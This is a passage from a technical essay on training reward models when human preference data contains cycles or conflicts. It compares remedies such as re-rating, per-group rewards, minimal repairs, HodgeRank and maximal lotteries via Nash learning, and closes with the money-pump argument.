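The model learns cycles when they are present. On artificial data made from UltraFeedback ratings, with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all, its accuracy rose from 50 percent to nearly 100. But a model can pick the best of four answers without representing a cycle, so RewardBench 2 can't show whether human preferences contain any. To find out, researchers would need sets of three answers for which people's preferences form the same cycle when they are asked again, and would have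 to check whether the cyclic term predicts the cycle's direction.

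## Choosing a response when no single reward fits

If a test rules out a single reward, the developer still has to train a model. The best response depends on why no single reward fits, and each response has its own risks.

| Likely cause | Response | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ask the raters again | More judgments | Raters repeat the same mistake |
| A good reason to judge differently in different contexts | Make the reward depend on context | Enough data for each context | The model mistakes one context for another |
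| Consistent raters who disagree | Fit several rewards | Several judgments from each rater | The fitted groups don't match real people |
| Gaps that don't quite add up | Use the nearest consistent scores | Very little computation | The scores override a clear majority |
| A few judgments that contradict the rest | Change as few as possible | Slow for long lists | Several repairs are equally good |
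| A stable cycle among acceptable answers | Train a policy without a reward | More complicated training | Users get different answers by chance |
| A stable conflict over something important | Leave it to people | Their time | Too many cases to decide |

### Asking again, and asking more

Repeating a comparison is the safest remedy because it overrides nobody's preferences. In the previous section, raters who gave the wrong verdict 20 percent of the time produced cycles in 16 percent of sets of three answers. If each rater judges every pair three times and the developer keeps the majority verdict, the error rate falls to 10.4 percent and the cycle rate to about 9 percent. These figures assume independent errors, and repetition won't correct a consistent bias such as always overrating long answers.

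Repeating only the judgments that form cycles takes less work, but it makes any data look more consistent. If coin flips decided every pairwise choice, a quarter of sets of three options would contain a cycle. Repeating only those sets would leave cycles in just 6.25 percent of all sets, though the choices would still be random. The developer should also repeat a random sample of the sets without cycles, to see how many now have one.

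Sometimes asking a different question is more useful than repeating the same one. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. If they prefer it only slightly and the other 40 percent find it much worse, B has the higher average reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, points out that one comparison per rater can't distinguish people who are all indifferent from people evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater can reveal the mix of rater types, provided their preferences have a suitable structure. For example, if the developer asks each person about the same pair twice, indifferent people contradict themselves half the time and people with strong views rarely do. The survey also suggests asking for the best of three answers, or recording how long each choice takes. Response times are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a slow rater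 may be undecided or just reading carefully.

### Separate rewards for contexts and groups

If raters have a good reason to judge an answer differently in different contexts, the reward can take the context as an input and give the answer a separate score for each one. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) notes that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service representative should behave differently. A joke about a lost parcel would therefore need a different score for each.

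Learning a separate reward for each context takes a lot of data. Three guidelines in five languages make 15 contexts, so each reward would have, on average, a fifteenth of the judgments to learn from. The trained model must also recognize the context it is in. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes checking whether a model that changes its behaviour for a clinician or a patient does so for the right reasons and not out of sycophancy. A reward that can vary with every detail of the context will fit any data, for the reason given in the section on encoding.

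When raters are each consistent but disagree with one another, the developer can fit several rewards. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the usual method sorts raters into clusters, by demographics or by their apparent preferences, and fits a reward to each cluster. The system can then show several answers, follow the reward closest to a user's preferences, or pick a reward at random. Matching rewards to users avoids most of the conflict, but according to the survey, it can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

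A developer who needs one answer for everybody has to combine the rewards, but the judgments don't determine how. In the survey's example, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the two groups' rewards gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so a rule that maximises the product favours the answer with broad appeal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such rules as different normative priorities. It also recommends that researchers report which preferences their safety limits exclude, and whether those limits mostly affect particular groups.

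Another problem with averaging Bradley-Terry rewards is that their size depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose one group prefers A to B in 90 percent of judgments, and an equally large group prefers B in 70 percent. The reward gaps are 2.20 in favour of A and 0.85 in favour of B, so the average favours A. But the second group may care just as much and have chosen less consistently because its members were more distracted.

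### Using the nearest consistent scores

Standard training already repairs inconsistent data in this way, whether or not the developer intends it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that the answer with the highest fitted reward wins the Borda count.

That winner may not be the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank red > green > blue and three rank blue > red > green. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue wins 6, so red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. This happens even though the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Without green as an option, blue would have won.

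Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that when the nearest rewards are equal, as in the 2/3 triangle, chance variation in training would probably leave one answer slightly ahead. The policy would then favour that answer for no good reason.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) measure how much a reward model loses by using one score per answer. They divide its excess prediction error into two parts. The first comes from answers that the model's internal representation doesn't distinguish, and the second from preferences among distinguishable answers that no scores can fit. If the representation doesn't distinguish A from C in the 2/3 triangle, "A or C" beats B exactly half the time and no cycle appears. A more detailed representation separates A from C and exposes the cycle. The best rewards are equal for all three answers either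 way, so the total error is the same and only its division between the two parts changes. A reward model can therefore appear free of cycles because its representation is too coarse to show them.

In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. The higher error at greater detail probably reflects how well the program fitted the rewards. It can't be a general limit on richer representations, because a reward can always ignore the added detail.

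Fitted rewards can also contradict a unanimous judgment. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons, which can outweigh the unanimous one.

### Changing the fewest judgments

The developer can instead look for the ranking that requires the fewest changes to the judgments. Raters can then review the judgments it overrules. Apart from the computing time, the main weakness of this method is that several rankings may tie. In the 2/3 triangle, reversing any one of the three majorities leaves a consistent ranking, so three rankings tie, and each puts a different answer first.

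*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* counts how many equally good repairs exist for directed graphs in which each possible arrow has a 50% chance of being present. A repair adds and removes arrows until the graph is a complete ranking. The counts cover every graph with up to five options and random samples of graphs with six and seven options.

| Options | Average number of equally good repairs | Graphs with a single best repair |
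|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 4% |

An earlier draft by niplav gave higher averages, 1.9 for two options and 39.9 for six. The average for two options is easy to check by hand. The graph has no arrows, one arrow in either direction, or both arrows, and these four cases have 2, 1, 1 and 2 best repairs respectively. The average is 1.5, as in the later version.

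These graphs are much less complete than a good preference dataset, because on average a quarter of the pairs have no arrow and another quarter have arrows both ways. If every pair has exactly one arrow, graphs of four options have an average of 1.5 best repairs instead of 4.9, since 48 of the 64 possible graphs have one best repair and the other 16 have three. Much of the ambiguity therefore comes from missing or tied comparisons, and collecting more judgments would reduce it.

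Repair by Hodge decomposition, the method behind HodgeRank, is fast and always gives one set of scores, up to a constant. It avoids choosing between equally good repairs by declaring ties, but the developer still doesn't know which of the tied answers to use. It also disturbs more of the original preferences. The essay reports that, with seven options, minimal repairs kept an average of about 93 percent of the internally consistent groups of options in order, compared with about 83 percent for HodgeRank, even though ties counted as keeping the order. If every option in a group beats every option outside it, a minimal repair always keeps that group on top. The essay found that HodgeRank also does this in every graph with up to five options, but has no proof that it does so in general.

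One of the essay's suggestions is to treat the equally good repairs as voters and combine their rankings. In the 2/3 triangle, the three repairs are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A majority vote among them reproduces the original cycle.

### A policy without a reward

No single reward fits the 2/3 triangle, but there is still a reasonable policy. Suppose the model gives each answer with probability 1/3, and someone proposes always giving A instead. A ties with itself, beats B in 2/3 of judgments and beats C in 1/3, so it wins

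(1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2

of the time. The same is true of B and C, and so of any mixture of the three. Raters don't prefer any alternative to the even mixture on average.

A probability distribution with this property is a maximal lottery. The margin M(i, j) is the share of raters who prefer answer i to answer j, minus the share who prefer j to i. A lottery p is maximal if

sum over i of p(i) × M(i, j) ≥ 0 for every answer j.

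At least one such lottery always exists, and a linear program can find one. If one answer beats every other answer by a majority, the lottery always picks that answer. In the colour example, it therefore picks blue.

For a cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B in 80 percent of judgments, B beats C in 60 percent and C beats A in 60 percent. The margins are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the lottery picks A and B 20 percent of the time each, and C 60 percent. C gets the highest probability because B, the only answer that beats it, loses so heavily to A that a small probability of A offsets B's advantage. A Bradley-Terry reward would rank A first because A has the highest average win rate, but a model that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C.

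Nobody can list every answer a language model might write, so Nash learning from human feedback works with whole policies. It trains a model of pairwise preferences, then trains the policy against competing policies, often earlier versions of itself. The goal is a Nash policy, which wins at least half the time against any opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this objective leads to a maximal lottery. In a controlled experiment, a model trained this way on a three-answer cycle gave each answer about 33 percent of the time. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, so the result is a compromise between the maximal lottery and the original model.

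Lotteries also have an advantage that doesn't depend on cycles. Suppose each rater has rewards between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how sharply choices follow those rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports bounds on the ratio of the best possible average reward to the average reward a policy achieves. For large η, the worst ratio is about η/2 for a maximal lottery and at least about η for standard reward learning without the penalty. No rule that uses only one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a lower ratio than the lottery does. The guarantee is still weak, because if η is 20, it allows an average reward of only about a tenth of the best possible.

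*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trains a model towards a Nash policy in stages, starting with the ordinary reward and adding the cyclic term later. Its best model won 44.75 percent of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, more than the baselines trained with other preference models. A language model judged those comparisons, so the result doesn't show that people preferred the answers or that the cyclic term captured cycles in human preferences.

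### Objections to lotteries

Choosing at random among three good birthday poems seems harmless. It is harder to defend if two patients ask whether to tell their families about a diagnosis and get opposite advice by chance. One defense is that a maximal lottery mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others, and that language models already choose their words at random. But varying the wording is different from varying the values behind the advice. A developer could treat users alike by drawing once and using the result for everyone, but in the 2/3 triangle two-thirds of raters would still prefer another answer.

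A lottery doesn't represent minorities in proportion to their numbers either. If 51 percent of raters prefer A to every other answer, the lottery always picks A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a population-proportional alternative for this reason.

A lottery also depends on which options are present. With only A and B from the 2/3 triangle, it always picks A. Adding C gives B a probability of 1/3, although nobody's opinion of A and B has changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues answer that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense. An option that the lottery never picks can be removed without affecting the rest, as green can in the colour example, whereas C matters because it beats A. This is a reasonable defence if the list of options is complete. In Nash learning, however, the options are only the answers that the competing policies generate, so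 an answer that none of them generates can't affect the result.

Near-duplicates cause a smaller problem. Suppose someone rewrites A, and the new version narrowly beats A but is otherwise equivalent. All of A's probability then moves to the rewrite. Users would hardly notice, because the two answers are nearly the same and B and C keep their probabilities.

### Leaving the conflict to people

The developer can also leave the conflict unresolved and ask people to decide each case. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this doesn't scale. If 1 percent of 10 million daily requests involved such a conflict, people would have to decide 100,000 cases a day. The paper also criticizes the alternatives, because a system that acts on values with no common scale must either weight them implicitly or break ties arbitrarily.

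People can save time by deciding a few typical cases and applying the results to similar ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that people can often agree on the outcome of a case while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Two reviewers might both reject an answer that reveals a patient's name, one to protect privacy and the other to protect trust in doctors. They may disagree about a new case in which the two principles lead to different decisions, for instance when the patient has died and nobody would learn of the disclosure.

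Some decisions can't vary by case or community. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* gives a shared safety policy as an example and argues that the procedure for reaching it has to be legitimate. A fair procedure can settle which policy to use without making the underlying values consistent.

### Whether values should fit together at all

The usual argument for consistent preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with A, they pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again but three pennies poorer. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* suggests that competitors may exploit such cycles in AI systems, and that systems able to modify themselves may remove the cycles to avoid waste.

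The argument assumes that the person accepts every trade. They could instead follow a rule of refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After exchanging A for C, they would refuse B because it is worse than A. This rule stops the money pump, but it leaves them with C even though they prefer B to C.

Someone whose preferences are only incomplete gives up less by following the rule. Suppose a rater can't rank a blunt answer against a gentle one, and still can't when a typo is added to the blunt answer. The rater might exchange the blunt answer for the gentle one, then the gentle one for the blunt one with the typo, and end up with something clearly worse than the original. The rule would have them refuse the second exchange, and they would lose nothing by refusing because they never preferred the version with the typo to the gentle answer. Money pumps are therefore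 a much better argument against cyclic preferences than against values that can't be compared.

Supporters of consistency sometimes also cite theorems. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, mentioned in the first section, doesn't show that anyone who violates its conditions will lose something. That conclusion requires further assumptions about how the person chooses, such as that they accept every trade.

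Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual is open to a money pump. In the population that fits the 2/3 triangle, every rater has a consistent ranking and would stop trading once they had their favourite. But a developer who retrained the model whenever a majority preferred another answer would go round the cycle forever, paying for each new model. A maximal lottery avoids this, because raters don't on average prefer any alternative to it. However, if the developer draws once for everyone and gets A, two-thirds of raters will prefer C to A, so the developer must also refuse to draw again.

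In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that values need to fit together across a society. They reject the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would come to agree on a single ethics. In their view, people with different values live together through conventions, courts and habits of compromise, and an AI system should follow the norms of the setting it is in. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) go further and treat rationality itself as a norm that varies between cultures. They also say that experience and culture form people's preferences, whereas most theories of rational choice take preferences as given.

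This differs from the question about money pumps, which concerns a single agent's preferences. Someone can believe that each person should be consistent without expecting everyone to agree.

The 2025 paper's main premise is that deep disagreements persist even when people have more education and information. It cites studies in support, but a disagreement can persist even when one side is mistaken. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information can settle some disagreements. The rater who overlooked a wrong dosage made an error, and local norms don't justify keeping it.

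They also concede that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely held norms about procedure and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. Some agreement is therefore necessary when the norms of different communities conflict over the same action. In one of their examples, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker and the couple can keep their different values, but a court has to decide whether the refusal is legal.

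Preference data may also be weaker evidence of values than either side assumes. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. A cycle in choices between answers might come from a badly designed question, even if the raters' values don't conflict.

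In many cases, the two positions are compatible. A person who talks loudly outdoors and quietly in a cinema can't be exploited for it, because the settings differ in a way that matters. But suppose an assistant approves a refund when the request mentions fairness and cancels it when the request mentions company policy. People could reverse the decision repeatedly by rewording the request, and each reversal would cost the company money even though the facts were the same. The developer should fix that inconsistency, whether or not people's values ever converge.
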